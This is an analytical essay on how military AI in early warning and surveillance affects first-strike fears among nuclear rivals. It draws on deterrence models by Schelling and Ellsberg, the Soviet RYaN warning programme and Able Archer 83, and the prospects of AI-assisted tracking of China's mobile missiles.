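# Military AI and First-Strike Fears Among Nuclear Rivals: Early Warning, Surveillance and Arms Competition

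## First-strike fear and why it creates demand for warning and reconnaissance

A nuclear-armed state deters attack by keeping the means to retaliate. If a rival could find and destroy those means before the state used them, deterrence would fail. Since the 1950s, governments have tried to prevent this by hiding and protecting their own weapons, building sensors that detect an attack early, and searching for their rivals' weapons. Artificial intelligence (AI) now affects all of this work, mainly as software that searches images and sensor data faster than analysts can. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reported in June 2025 that all nine nuclear-armed states (China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) were both modernising their nuclear forces and investing in military AI.

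A state may buy better warning or surveillance only to avoid surprise, but its rival may see this as preparation for an attack and respond with more missiles, a faster launch procedure or better sensors of its own. The theory behind this worry is much older than military AI and simple enough to work through with numbers.

### Basic terms and two kinds of stability

A first strike is an attack meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent can use them. It is a form of counterforce, which means attacking weapons, launchers and command systems rather than cities. A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation. The bar for completely disarming an opponent is therefore very high. Loss (2019) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* that even one surviving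 warhead could do damage that no attacker would accept.

Two ways of using nuclear weapons depend heavily on information. Pre-emption means striking first when a government believes, from signs of its opponent's intentions, that an attack is imminent. Launch on warning means retaliating after sensors detect incoming missiles but before they land. Early warning covers the satellites, radars and analysis that detect an attack under way or in preparation. Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) covers the sensors and analysis that find, identify and track targets. Alarms and orders pass through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people and systems a government uses to warn, direct and restrain its nuclear forces.

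Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state sees an advantage in striking first, even in a crisis. Some authors stretch the term to cover the absence of any war between nuclear powers. The introduction to a recent essay collection, *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, reports that the term has also been stretched to cover the spread of militarily useful technology to more states. Loss separates two components that matter for nuclear rivalries. Crisis stability is the absence of pressure to strike during a confrontation, and it depends on psychology and perception as well as the forces themselves. Arms-race stability is the absence of incentives to build up nuclear forces.

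A state can gain crisis stability and lose arms-race stability. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, observes that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 of which only a tenth would survive. A government with vulnerable bombers can reach the same retaliatory force by protecting a few or buying many, but buying many also gives it a far larger first strike. Submarines and mobile missiles are hard to destroy, so they can calm a crisis, but they can still set off a round of weapons building. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, says the United States, China and Russia are all seeking to upgrade their arsenals to close perceived gaps in deterrence, partly by deploying more strategic weapons. This buildup is a sign of weak arms-race stability, whether or not any of the three would feel pressed to fire first.

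### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Thomas Schelling, an American economist, used the example of a burglar to explain the pressure to strike first. A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but either may shoot because each may believe that the other is about to shoot in self-defence. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether such fears can multiply between two players who both reason correctly and understand their predicament.

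A simple model shows how fear of attack can push a state to strike first. Suppose the state loses nothing in peace, *a* if it strikes first, because some of the rival's weapons will survive and be used in retaliation, and a larger amount, *b*, if the rival strikes first. If the state puts the chance of an attack at *q*, waiting has an expected loss of *qb*, while striking first has a certain loss of *a*. Striking first therefore has the smaller expected loss when *q* is greater than *a/b*. Ellsberg (1960), in the RAND Corporation paper *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, named this threshold the "critical risk". His general formula divides the difference in value between peace and striking first by the difference between peace and suffering the first strike.

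If a state, Blue, has *b* at 100 and *a* at 80, its threshold is 0.8. In a bad week, Blue's leaders might put the chance of an attack by their rival, Red, at 0.4. Waiting then has an expected loss of 40 and striking has an expected loss of 80, so they wait. If Blue then gets much better at locating Red's launchers, a Blue first strike would destroy more of them and less retaliation would follow. This lowers *a* to 30 and the threshold to 0.3. With the same estimate of 0.4, striking now has a lower expected loss than waiting, 30 against 40, even though Red has done nothing new and Blue's leaders need not have become any more aggressive.

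Red has more to fear for two reasons. Before the change, it could expect Blue to hold back unless Blue was nearly certain that Red was about to attack. Now a large Red exercise or a faulty Blue radar could push Blue's estimate of that risk past its threshold, so Red has to raise its own estimate of the chance that Blue will attack. Red's threshold also drops, because a Blue strike would now do it more harm. If Red's loss from suffering a first strike rises from 100 to 120 while its loss from striking first stays at 80, its threshold falls from 0.8 to about 0.67. Blue's planners can work this out too, which gives them reason to raise their estimate of the chance that Red will attack.

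Ellsberg applied the reasoning to a contemporary proposal to place American missiles in Europe on fixed, unprotected sites. Soviet forces could easily destroy these missiles in a surprise attack, so although they seemed to strengthen deterrence by adding to the weapons facing the Soviet Union, they would add little to the damage it would suffer if it struck first. They would also make an American first strike more effective, and so lower the threshold on both sides. Submarines and protected or mobile missiles raise the threshold by pushing *a* up towards *b*. When the two are equal, the threshold is 1, and a state would gain nothing by striking even if it were certain that an attack was coming.

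The model treats a government as a single decision-maker with two choices, but a real government can also disperse its forces, raise its alert level, telephone the other side, or wait and retaliate after an attack. It assumes that striking brings the same loss whatever the rival intended, and it ignores any horror at killing millions of people. It also assumes that waiting brings no loss if no nuclear attack comes, which is wrong for a state that is losing a conventional war. If that loss is 20 instead of zero, Blue's threshold falls again, from 0.3 to 0.125. Ellsberg warned that Soviet behaviour might be impulsive, badly coordinated or the unauthorised act of a subordinate, and he claimed only that his scheme was "a machine for asking useful questions".

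Schelling's result is less intuitive than the burglar story suggests, because fear in his model does not build up by degrees. The model scores peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, suffering one at −0.5 and simultaneous attack at 0. Each side has a fixed probability, known to both, of attacking for no good reason. If that probability is 0.2 on each side, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both hold back. At 0.8, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. The threshold is 0.5. Either the underlying danger is small enough to live with, or it passes the threshold for at least one side and war becomes certain.

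Schelling restores the gradual spiral by adding an imperfect warning system, which can mistake a seagull for an attacking aircraft or the reverse. For a given level of spending, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A frightened government will demand less evidence before it declares an attack. That makes it more likely to "retaliate" against an attack that never happened, which gives its rival a reason to demand less evidence too. Both would be safer if they agreed to demand more evidence, but neither could check that the other had done so, because the standard of evidence is a rule for future decisions and leaves no trace in the hardware. Software that classifies radar or infrared signals presents the same difficulty, because an operator can change its alarm threshold in a moment and no satellite can photograph the setting.

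### Why surveillance alarms the side under surveillance

A security dilemma arises when one state's measures to protect itself look threatening to another, which responds in kind and leaves the first no safer. Surveillance is prone to this because the information it provides can affect both sides of the inequality above. It can correct the estimate *q*, so that a state recognizes a rival's exercise as an exercise, but it can also reduce *a* by showing where the rival's weapons are. The rival has to plan for that reduction in *a*, even though the state buying the surveillance may care only about *q*.

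Imaging satellites are the clearest example of sensors that serve both warning and targeting. A satellite that passes over a missile garrison can show that the launchers have left, an early sign of danger, and where they can now be attacked. Infrared early-warning satellites can also add to first-strike fears, even though they detect the heat of a launch and cannot find a missile that is still hidden. SIPRI notes that American ones detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks and can trigger missile defences. A defence that can stop part of a weakened retaliation makes striking first less dangerous. SIPRI uses these satellites as an example of entanglement, the use of the same missiles, sensors or command links for conventional and nuclear missions. If a state blinded such a satellite to win a conventional battle, it could seem to be preparing a nuclear attack.

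Surveillance can also reassure. Schelling praised the American "open skies" proposal of 1955, a plan for mutual aerial inspection, arguing that a state with no plan to attack should want its enemy to see that. This works when both sides look and they see forces held in reserve, but it works badly for a state whose missiles survive only by staying hidden.

In *Waltzing into uncertainty*, a study of Russian ideas about deterrence, Zatsepina (2026) argues that AI worsens the dilemma because outsiders find the software hard to verify or constrain. An opponent who cannot tell whether a program helps interpret warnings or pick targets may assume the worst. This seems right but incomplete, because opacity can also hide a capability that would have caused alarm. A rival reacts to what it believes about the software, and that belief may rest on little more than speeches and budget documents.

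Militaries can use AI at four points between the sensor and the decision, the first of which is detection. A program that has learned the pattern of a missile launch can flag a launch sooner than a person watching a screen, and another can search thousands of images for vehicles of a certain shape. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes a problem specific to warning: there is no large record of nuclear attacks, so developers have to train the software on simulated ones, and an opponent may find ways to deceive it.

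The next step is fusion, which combines radar, infrared, images and intercepted signals into one account. The gain is mostly speed. Horowitz describes algorithms that could merge ISR data from many sources quickly enough to follow targets in near real time. Fusion can also make warning more reliable, because other sensors may not confirm a false signal from one of them.

Tracking is the step that most directly threatens a second strike. A mobile launcher, a vehicle that carries and fires a missile, survives by moving and hiding, so an old photograph of it has little value to an attacker. Drones that stay overhead and use software to follow a target could make launchers easier to track, though the practical difficulties are large. Horowitz considers sensors, laid in advance at sea chokepoints such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, that could detect passing missile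 submarines.

The last point concerns advice from decision-support systems, which are software that analyses data and offers a commander assessments or options without taking the decision. SIPRI warns that an opaque recommendation from such a system can bias a commander towards acting. Horowitz cites experiments by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse on a monitoring task than people with none. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its advice when their training and other valid instruments contradicted it. Psychologists call this automation bias. It makes the common assurance that a human will always take the nuclear decision less reassuring, because a person who defers to the system adds little judgement of their own.

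### Flight time and decision time

How long a state can wait for better information depends partly on distance. Decision time is what leaders have left after three subtractions:

decision time = flight time − detection − assessment − sending of orders

The flight time of a ballistic missile can be estimated roughly from its range. The missile burns its engines briefly and then coasts like a thrown stone. On a flat Earth with no air, a stone thrown at speed *v* goes furthest at an angle of 45 degrees. It lands at a distance *R* = *v*²/*g*, where *g* is the acceleration of gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared, and it stays in the air for √2 × *v*/*g*. Replacing *v* with √(*Rg*) gives a flight time of √(2*R*/*g*). The 45-degree path is called the minimum-energy path because it needs the least speed to cover a given distance.

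| Range | Flat-Earth estimate | Minimum-energy path over a round Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 600 km | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 1,800 km | 10 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 10,000 km | 24 minutes | 32 minutes |

Powered ascent adds a minute or two to the shorter flights and several minutes to the longest. The flat-Earth formula is accurate enough for neighbouring countries but not for flights between continents, which are usually put at about 30 minutes. On a 10,000-kilometre flight, the ground curves away beneath the missile, so it has further to fall. The missile also climbs to about 1,300 kilometres, where gravity is almost a third weaker, so it comes down more slowly. A missile on a flatter path than the minimum-energy one arrives sooner, but has a shorter range or carries a smaller payload.

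If detection, assessment and sending orders take seven minutes in total (an illustrative figure), a 30-minute missile flight leaves 23 minutes for a decision and a ten-minute flight leaves three. A six-minute flight ends before any order could go out. Software that saves one minute hardly matters in the first case, adds a third to the decision time in the second, and still leaves no time in the third. AI in early warning therefore helps most at middle distances, and neighbours with very short flight times face a problem that faster analysis cannot solve. SIPRI adds that proximity increases the pressure to retaliate at once by shortening the window, but may also make a state hesitate to use nuclear weapons where the fallout could drift back over its own territory.

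Warning time matters less to a government whose forces can survive an attack. Schelling argued that secure retaliatory forces reduce the need to react quickly to what may be a false alarm. A submarine at sea gives its government hours or days to decide how to respond, which no radar can provide. States that doubt their weapons would survive need fast warning the most, and a false warning is also most dangerous for them.

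### Does AI undermine stability?

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, sets out both sides of the debate and finds that logic alone cannot settle it. Militaries have only begun to bring AI into their nuclear systems, so there is very little evidence on how they behave when they use it.

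There are several arguments for alarm about military AI. Confidence in automated warning could lead a state to employ fewer watch officers or give their judgment less weight, leaving nobody to doubt the machine's warning, as a Soviet officer did in 1983. Better surveillance could make governments doubt their ability to retaliate after a first strike. States might arm uncrewed submarines or aircraft with nuclear weapons and lose some control over them. Even without AI in any nuclear system, conventional war could move so fast that a government, afraid of losing its leaders or forces in the opening hours, adopts launch on warning or gives commanders advance authority to fire.

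Horowitz counters that many of the frightening scenarios require militaries to act against their own interests. Officers want weapons that work, and they test them. They also dislike giving up control over the most destructive ones. Leaders do not want to limit their own options. Software might prevent errors by tired and badly trained people, and earlier detection could give a president extra minutes to decide. Knowing where a launcher is at one moment falls far short of being able to destroy every launcher at once, and the ocean remains hard to search because of limits on battery power and underwater communication that better algorithms do not remove. For a state with few weapons, long-endurance uncrewed platforms might even make retaliation more certain.

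Few writers see only dangers or only benefits. NTI (2025), an American organisation that works on nuclear security, lists new vulnerabilities and new routes to escalation among the risks of AI and related technologies, and better confidence in warning and greater arms-race stability among the opportunities. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that many of the experts who fear destabilising effects also recognise stabilising ones. Zatsepina accepts the helpful uses in theory but doubts that they will appear, because they depend on transparent software, shared protocols and mutual trust, which rivals seldom have. That objection is strong for joint projects such as treaty verification, but weaker for a state that uses AI to filter out its own false alarms, because doing so does not require trust in other states.

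The disagreement about surveillance depends partly on how good an attack has to be. If the aim is to disarm a rival completely, the sceptics have the better argument, since missing a handful of launchers ruins the plan. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, contends that a large lead in AI could overturn even that argument. Loss doubts that AI can deliver the certainty a disarming strike requires, but still sees danger in a "good enough" capability. Leaders who believe that an attack is coming compare a first strike with being struck first, rather than with peace, so a strike that destroys most of the enemy's missiles may look worthwhile. In this case, *a* has fallen to 30 but is still far from zero. Loss expects rivals to hedge against the capability before it is complete, sometimes in ways that make a first strike more tempting.

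Horowitz also argues that trust in a new technology changes over time. Users tend to trust it too much at first, too little after it disappoints them, and about as much as it deserves only once they have experience with it. The early stage is the most dangerous, because operators may believe a false alarm or leaders may take risks because they overestimate their surveillance. Distrust can also do harm, because a government may ignore software that could have exposed a false warning. He allows that a little excess doubt may be useful in missile warning.

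Horowitz's main proposition is that the more confident a nuclear-armed state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) made an earlier version of this claim about automation in general. The reasoning is that a state that expects to be able to retaliate gains little from a faster or more automatic response and would suffer the consequences of its errors, while a state that expects to lose its weapons in the first minutes of an attack may prefer an unreliable system to none. Horowitz names North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, as countries that might find automation more tempting, and suggests that American officials have been unenthusiastic about AI in core nuclear functions because they trust their existing forces.

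If the proposition holds, one state's AI-assisted surveillance makes a rival less confident in its second-strike capability, and the rival then accepts riskier automation in its own warning and launch systems. The states with the most to gain from an agreement on human control would also be the least willing to sign one, a difficulty that Horowitz acknowledges.

The proposed link between a government's lack of confidence in its arsenal's survivability and its interest in automation calls for caution. Russia has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear delivery systems despite its large arsenal. Horowitz attributes this to Russia's perceived weakness in conventional forces, which leads it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That explanation is plausible, but it adds a second cause. The argument also easily becomes circular if an observer infers a government's lack of confidence from its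 interest in automation and then treats that interest as confirmation. Confidence has to be assessed from other evidence, such as the number of submarines on patrol, the share of missiles that are mobile, or what officials say about survivability. Horowitz himself calls the matter an empirical question that the coming years will help answer.

### Three tests of an arms-race reaction

Two rivals that buy similar sensors in the same decade may be reacting to each other, or they may be buying what every modern military buys. Three tests help tell the difference.

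Timing is the easiest test to apply and rules out the most. A programme cannot be a response to a rival's capability if it began before anyone knew of or expected that capability. Satellites and radars take years to go from approval to service, so the relevant date for the response is when the state decided to build it. For the rival's programme, the relevant date is when it became known or expected, not when it entered service, because states hedge in advance, as Loss predicts they will against improving counterforce.

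The reasons officials gave are also evidence. A planning document or budget request that names a specific foreign system is better evidence than a speech about threats in general. Private records are better than either, because officials also use public statements to win money and impress opponents. In Zatsepina's material on Russia, leaders present Western military AI as a threat and speak of the need to catch up. This is evidence of rivalry, but it does not connect a particular Russian purchase to a particular American sensor.

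The last test is whether the state would have bought the same system at about the same time had the rival done nothing, since another motive may explain the purchase equally well. Horowitz suggests that an autocrat who distrusts his own officers may want automation so that fewer people stand between him and the launch order, even if he has no foreign rival. Armed services also compete for budgets, manufacturers lobby, governments like the prestige of a space programme, and a satellite bought with one neighbour in mind can watch another. When the dates fit and officials name the rival's capability, the evidence is consistent with a reaction to the rival, but it does not establish one if a domestic motive predicts the purchase equally well.

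## The Soviet Union, Pershing II and the RYaN warning programme

In December 1979 NATO decided to station 572 new American missiles in Western Europe. Most were slow cruise missiles, but 108 were Pershing IIs, ballistic missiles on mobile launchers. These would replace an older, shorter-range Pershing in West Germany. NATO cited the SS-20, a mobile missile that the Soviet Union had begun to deploy within range of Western Europe, as the reason for the decision, and offered to negotiate limits on both the SS-20 and the new American missiles. Soviet leaders saw the Pershing II as a first-strike weapon. Their response is the best-documented case of a government investing in computerised warning while facing missiles that could reach it within minutes.

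### Eight minutes' warning for Moscow

Much of the evidence on Soviet warning times comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a formerly top-secret study by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. In the late 1970s, Soviet radars would have given about 13 minutes' warning of American land-based missiles and between 5 and 15 minutes' warning of submarine-launched ones. Moscow added radars and launch-detection satellites, and by 1983 it could expect about 30 minutes for land-based missiles and a little over 15 for submarine-launched ones. Soviet planners then calculated that the Pershing II would cut the warning of an attack on Moscow to about eight minutes, less than they had for land-based missiles before the improvements.

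The Board believed that at most three political leaders could authorise a nuclear launch, and that with the shortest warning the General Secretary might have to act alone, possibly on the way to a bunker. Missile crews were fast enough, since in exercises some launched within three minutes of receiving an order, but the order might never come. A force of 108 Pershing IIs could not destroy the Soviet arsenal, but a few might kill the people who controlled it and so weaken any retaliation. Illness among Soviet leaders increased this danger. Leonid Brezhnev died in November 1982, and his successor, Yuri Andropov, disappeared from public view in August 1983 and died the following February.

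It was also unclear whether the Pershing II could reach Moscow. The United States gave its range as 1,800 kilometres, and the bases in south-western Germany were roughly 2,000 kilometres from the city. Warsaw Pact sources credited it with a range of 2,500 kilometres, an accuracy of 30 metres and an earth-penetrating warhead, which would have endangered the leadership's bunkers. Participants at a Moscow conference in January 1983 put the flight time at five to six minutes, but on a minimum-energy path the flight to Moscow would take about 11 or 12. The estimate of eight minutes' warning is more believable. Soviet satellites watched missile fields in the United States, so radar would probably have detected a Pershing only some way into its flight.

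Soviet officials had a reason to exaggerate, since they were campaigning in Western Europe to stop the Pershing II deployment. But they also had grounds for honest doubt about the missile's range, because a missile flies further with a lighter warhead and photographs cannot show a warhead's weight. Secret Soviet papers suggest that at least part of the fear was real. In February 1983 the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, told its London station that the Pershing II's short flight time made warning especially difficult, and the KGB had no propaganda motive for misleading its own officers.

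### How RYaN worked

The order to London was part of a programme called RYaN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". Andropov announced it in May 1981, when he still headed the KGB. Radar can detect missiles only after launch, but a government planning a surprise attack must first take decisions, alert its forces and shelter its leaders. The KGB estimated that a strike would come seven to ten days after a preliminary NATO decision. Agents who noticed the preparations could therefore give Soviet leaders days to respond, rather than the minutes that the best radar could provide.

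The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), which survives in East German files, lists signs that agents could observe. To uncover a political decision to attack, agents were to look for extraordinary meetings of the National Security Council, signs of which included a large number of official cars parked at the White House. Other signs in the catalogue included former presidents arriving in Washington, officials leaving balls and dinners at the same moment, and Pershing batteries moving to their operating areas. According to *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a study of the East German files by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, the catalogue had grown to 292 indicators by 1986. The Stasi, the East German security service, thought it could cover 226 of them.

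The length of the list was a weakness. If each of the 292 signs had a 2 per cent chance of appearing on an ordinary day (an invented figure), about six would appear each day on average with no attack in preparation. A real attack might add few more. Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, explained why to East German colleagues in August 1984. Their chief, Markus Wolf, recorded the explanation in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984). Shapkin said that about a third of Western nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a government could order a strike without taking many of the measures on the list. He wanted to keep only the signs that no attacker could avoid producing. The KGB had set aside 300 posts for RYaN and wanted equipment that could evaluate reports in real time, but much of this was still only planned.

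The Board also describes a KGB computer model, though the declassified text conceals the sources. Soviet specialists began developing it in the mid-1970s to measure the "correlation of forces", their term for the overall balance of military, economic and political power. About 200 employees supplied data for some 40,000 weighted items, including details of the state budget, the labour force and currency reserves. The program fixed American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a share of it. Its designers considered the Soviet Union safe from a first strike at 60 and preferred 70, but in 1984 the score was 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security.

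The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, reportedly received the results once a month, but it is unclear what its members did with them. The Board repeats a claim that a score below 40 would have led to a pre-emptive attack within weeks. But it found no link between the model and military operational plans, and no evidence that the Politburo made contingency plans based on the scores.

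Even with perfect data, the score would have been a poor measure of the risk of an American first strike. A president considering one would want to know how many Soviet warheads might survive, and shortages of labour or foreign currency have almost no effect on that number. The designers assumed that Soviet weakness would tempt the United States to attack, and they treated that temptation as a sign of intent. Because the Soviet economy was falling behind for domestic reasons, the score could have kept dropping even if the United States had changed nothing.

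Headquarters also distorted the search for indicators by rewarding alarming answers. Stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks whether or not they had learned anything. Officers in London did not believe that an attack was coming, but they sent whatever fitted the questions. In March 1984 the London station took a story about a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and cabled it to Moscow as a matter "of strategic importance". KGB reports usually omitted their exact source, so readers in Moscow could not easily tell that this one came from the press. A local appeal for blood donors also matched an indicator on the list, and headquarters praised the report about it as especially interesting.

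The Board called this a self-reinforcing cycle, in which anxious leaders asked for more reports, which made them more anxious. Better software in Moscow would have done little to break the cycle because the reports were already biased before they reached a computer.

Historians disagree about how much of RYaN existed in 1983. The Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* describes it as the biggest peacetime intelligence operation in Soviet history. Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, draws on archives across the former Warsaw Pact and calls it a fledgling research and development project. A month before the crisis of November 1983, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, Vladimir Kryuchkov, told the Stasi that the fundamental decisions had yet to be made. The East Germans began systematic collection only in 1985, as Schaefer and colleagues confirm. Miles argues persuasively that the integrated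 computer system meant to process reports from all the allied services was unfinished. His evidence is less relevant to the older strength model and the orders to London, since officers could send alarming cables without that system.

### Perimeter and faster launches

The Soviet armed forces also prepared to fire sooner. Before 1980, missile submarines on duty status had to be able to launch within four hours of an order. By the mid-1980s the navy had cut this to 20 minutes. In January 1983 the military added an alert condition for a surprise attack already in progress, which commanders could declare at any state of readiness.

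Perimeter, a semi-automatic system sometimes called Dead Hand, was meant to allow the Soviet Union to retaliate even if its leaders died before giving an order. In most accounts, which Horowitz summarises, the system would notify the General Staff if it detected a nuclear attack, then wait for a response. If none came, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire communication rockets, which would relay the order to launch at the United States. In this version, people would still carry out the order.

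Horowitz notes that accounts differ on how Perimeter functioned and whether it was ever fully deployed. An important question is whether a crew could refuse to act on a false detection. The sources, which include interviews conducted with Soviet insiders in the early 1990s, are hard to reconcile with what American intelligence believed. The Board wrote in 1990 that if the Soviet leadership failed to start the authorisation procedure, the arsenal would probably "sit by, helpless". Either Perimeter was not working in the years the Board studied, or American intelligence did not know about it.

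A system of this kind can calm a crisis, even if it is secret, because leaders who expect retaliation to follow their deaths have less reason to launch on warning when they have eight minutes to decide. But it can deter an attack only if the enemy knows it exists. A false detection, combined with a breakdown in communications, could also start a war that no leader had ordered.

### The dispute over Able Archer 83

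From 7 to 11 November 1983, shortly before the first Pershing IIs arrived, NATO staffs rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an annual exercise called Able Archer. The scenario began with a Soviet invasion and ended in all-out nuclear war. That year's exercise tested new release procedures and simulated moving forces from normal readiness to general alert. Soviet planners had reason to be wary, because their own war plans used exercises as cover for an attack.

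Those who believe the Soviet Union feared an attack point to what its forces did. According to the Board, they flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than in previous years, and moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage sites to the units that would deliver them. They suspended all other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London secretly working for Britain, later described an urgent telegram of 8 or 9 November that reported an alert at American bases and implied that the countdown to a first strike might have begun. The Board concluded that the United States may have put relations "on a hair trigger", though it found the depth of Soviet concern hard to gauge. The National Security Archive (2015), a research organisation in Washington that fought for 12 years to have the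 study released, took it as confirmation that the war scare "was real".

Miles, like the historians Mark Kramer and Gordon Barrass, doubts that Able Archer nearly led to war. He points out that Gordievsky's telegram has never been found, and that most accounts of a near-war depend on Gordievsky's recollections. An East German military briefing accurately described the exercise's scenario in advance and explained that its nuclear phase did not reflect NATO's real view of the world situation. A Stasi spy at NATO headquarters saw no preparations for war. The Politburo had held an emergency meeting in September after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, but its first meeting after Able Archer dealt only with domestic business. Miles also argues that generals who expected an attack would not have so readily accepted duty officer Stanislav Petrov's decision that September to dismiss a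 false satellite alarm.

The argument depends partly on dates. Miles puts the end of the Soviet alert on 9 November, the day the scenario turned nuclear, when frightened commanders would be unlikely to relax. The Board says only that the alert was over by 11 November. The length of the exercise is also disputed. A letter in Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 less frightening than many have claimed* (2017) corrects Barrass for starting it on 2 November.

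Much of the Soviet record remains closed, including the KGB's archive, so both camps rely on indirect evidence. The sceptics use allied files and the memories of retired officials, who may have preferred to appear calm. Their opponents depend on a defector and on American interpretations of Soviet troop movements. There is no good evidence that the Politburo considered a pre-emptive strike, and the claim that war nearly broke out is probably wrong. There is better evidence that the Soviet military took precautions. Miles accepts that some units raised their readiness, but he sees this as ordinary signalling during a large NATO exercise and a Soviet national holiday.

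American analysts judged in 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent war. The Board objected that the analysts had asked only which explanation was most likely, and not which mistake would be worst. Dismissing real Soviet fear as propaganda could have led to war, a far worse result than any from mistaking propaganda for fear. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, acted on the safer assumption without any guidance. When he saw the Soviet alert, he advised against a matching American one, which Soviet observers might have taken as further evidence of an attack.

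### The INF Treaty and the tests of reaction

Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks in Geneva when the first Pershing IIs arrived. Talks resumed in 1985, the year Mikhail Gorbachev took power, and in December 1987 he and President Ronald Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them under on-site inspection. The dispute over whether the Pershing II's range was 1,800 or 2,500 kilometres no longer mattered, because the treaty covered both. By the Board's figures, Moscow's shortest warning time rose from about eight minutes to a little over 15, the time a submarine-launched missile would take. The ban lasted until 2019, and intermediate-range missiles are now returning to Europe.

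The Soviet effort began too early for the Pershing II to have been its origin. The KGB began its strength model in the mid-1970s, years before NATO decided to deploy the missile, and most histories date the start of Perimeter to the same period. The improvements to radars and satellites also began in the 1970s. Only the search for indicators, which Andropov announced 17 months after NATO's decision and well before any missile arrived, came at a time consistent with a response. NATO's decision was more clearly a response, because the SS-20 came first and the alliance named it as the reason.

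Soviet officials' stated reasons suggest that they grew more concerned about the missile. In 1981 Andropov spoke of American preparations for war in general, but by February 1983 the KGB was naming the Pershing II and its flight time in secret orders. This is good evidence that the missile made the search more urgent.

Other motives could have produced much of the same programme. Soviet commanders remembered the German surprise attack of 1941, and Warsaw Pact analysts also feared two accurate long-range American missiles, the MX and the Trident D-5. RYaN continued after the treaty removed the Pershing II. *About results of intelligence activities to note indicators* (1988), a report for the month after the signing, still lists new "situation rooms" in West German ministries among the possible signs of attack. According to Miles, the KGB ended the programme only in late 1991. The Pershing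 II therefore probably intensified an existing fear, while the wider rivalry and bureaucratic habit sustained the programme.

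## Can the United States find China's mobile missiles with AI?

Soviet leaders feared that the Pershing II would arrive before they could give an order. Chinese planners also worry that the United States might locate the weapons meant to survive its first strike. China relies heavily on mobile launchers that carry intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and avoid attack by moving between garrisons, roads and underground sites. If American sensors and software could follow all of these launchers at once, China might lose its second-strike capability even if the United States built no more nuclear weapons. AI can make a launcher easier to notice and recognise, but it does much less to shorten the time between seeing a launcher and hitting it. Whether a moving launcher survives depends mostly on those minutes.

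### From detection to destruction

Planners would begin the search in peacetime by mapping an opponent's garrisons, patrol routes, routines and communications, according to Lieber and Press (2017), two American political scientists who argue that nuclear forces everywhere are becoming easier to destroy. AI suits this work well because it can find patterns in years of stored images that no team of analysts has time to find, and because in peacetime there is still time to correct mistakes.

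In a crisis, the attacker has to detect, identify and track each launcher, pass its location to a weapon and destroy it.

Detection means noticing that something on the ground might be a launcher. The main tool is synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes collected along a satellite's path into a detailed image and works at night and through cloud. These satellites once could not image moving vehicles, but newer processing can pick them out and estimate their speed and direction. Lieber and Press note that even civilian radar satellites can scan a strip about 150 kilometres wide for truck-sized moving objects. Such scans produce far more data than people can examine, so AI probably helps more with detection than with any later step.

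Identification means deciding whether a truck is a launcher, which is hard because launchers are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 launchers are driving among 100,000 other large trucks, and a program classifies 99 per cent of each correctly. It flags 99 launchers and 1,000 ordinary trucks, so about ten out of every eleven alarms are false. If a second sensor with the same accuracy checks every alarm, 98 launchers and only ten ordinary trucks remain. This drop in false alarms is the strongest argument for combining data from different sensors, but it depends on the sensors making different mistakes, and a good decoy may fool both.

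Tracking means following a launcher after it has been found. Bracken (2020), in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, expects progress to come from "high touch" reconnaissance, in which drones, satellites, phone signals, hacked computers and informers each make frequent, unnoticed contact with the target. No single source would be enough, and AI would be needed to direct them all and combine what they collect. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, similarly says that hiding from a camera is no longer enough if a radar is also searching. Software can also estimate where a launcher went while unobserved, but the estimate becomes less accurate at every road junction.

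The last two steps depend less on data. Software can match weapons to targets in seconds, but the president must still order a nuclear strike, and the missile takes time to reach its target.

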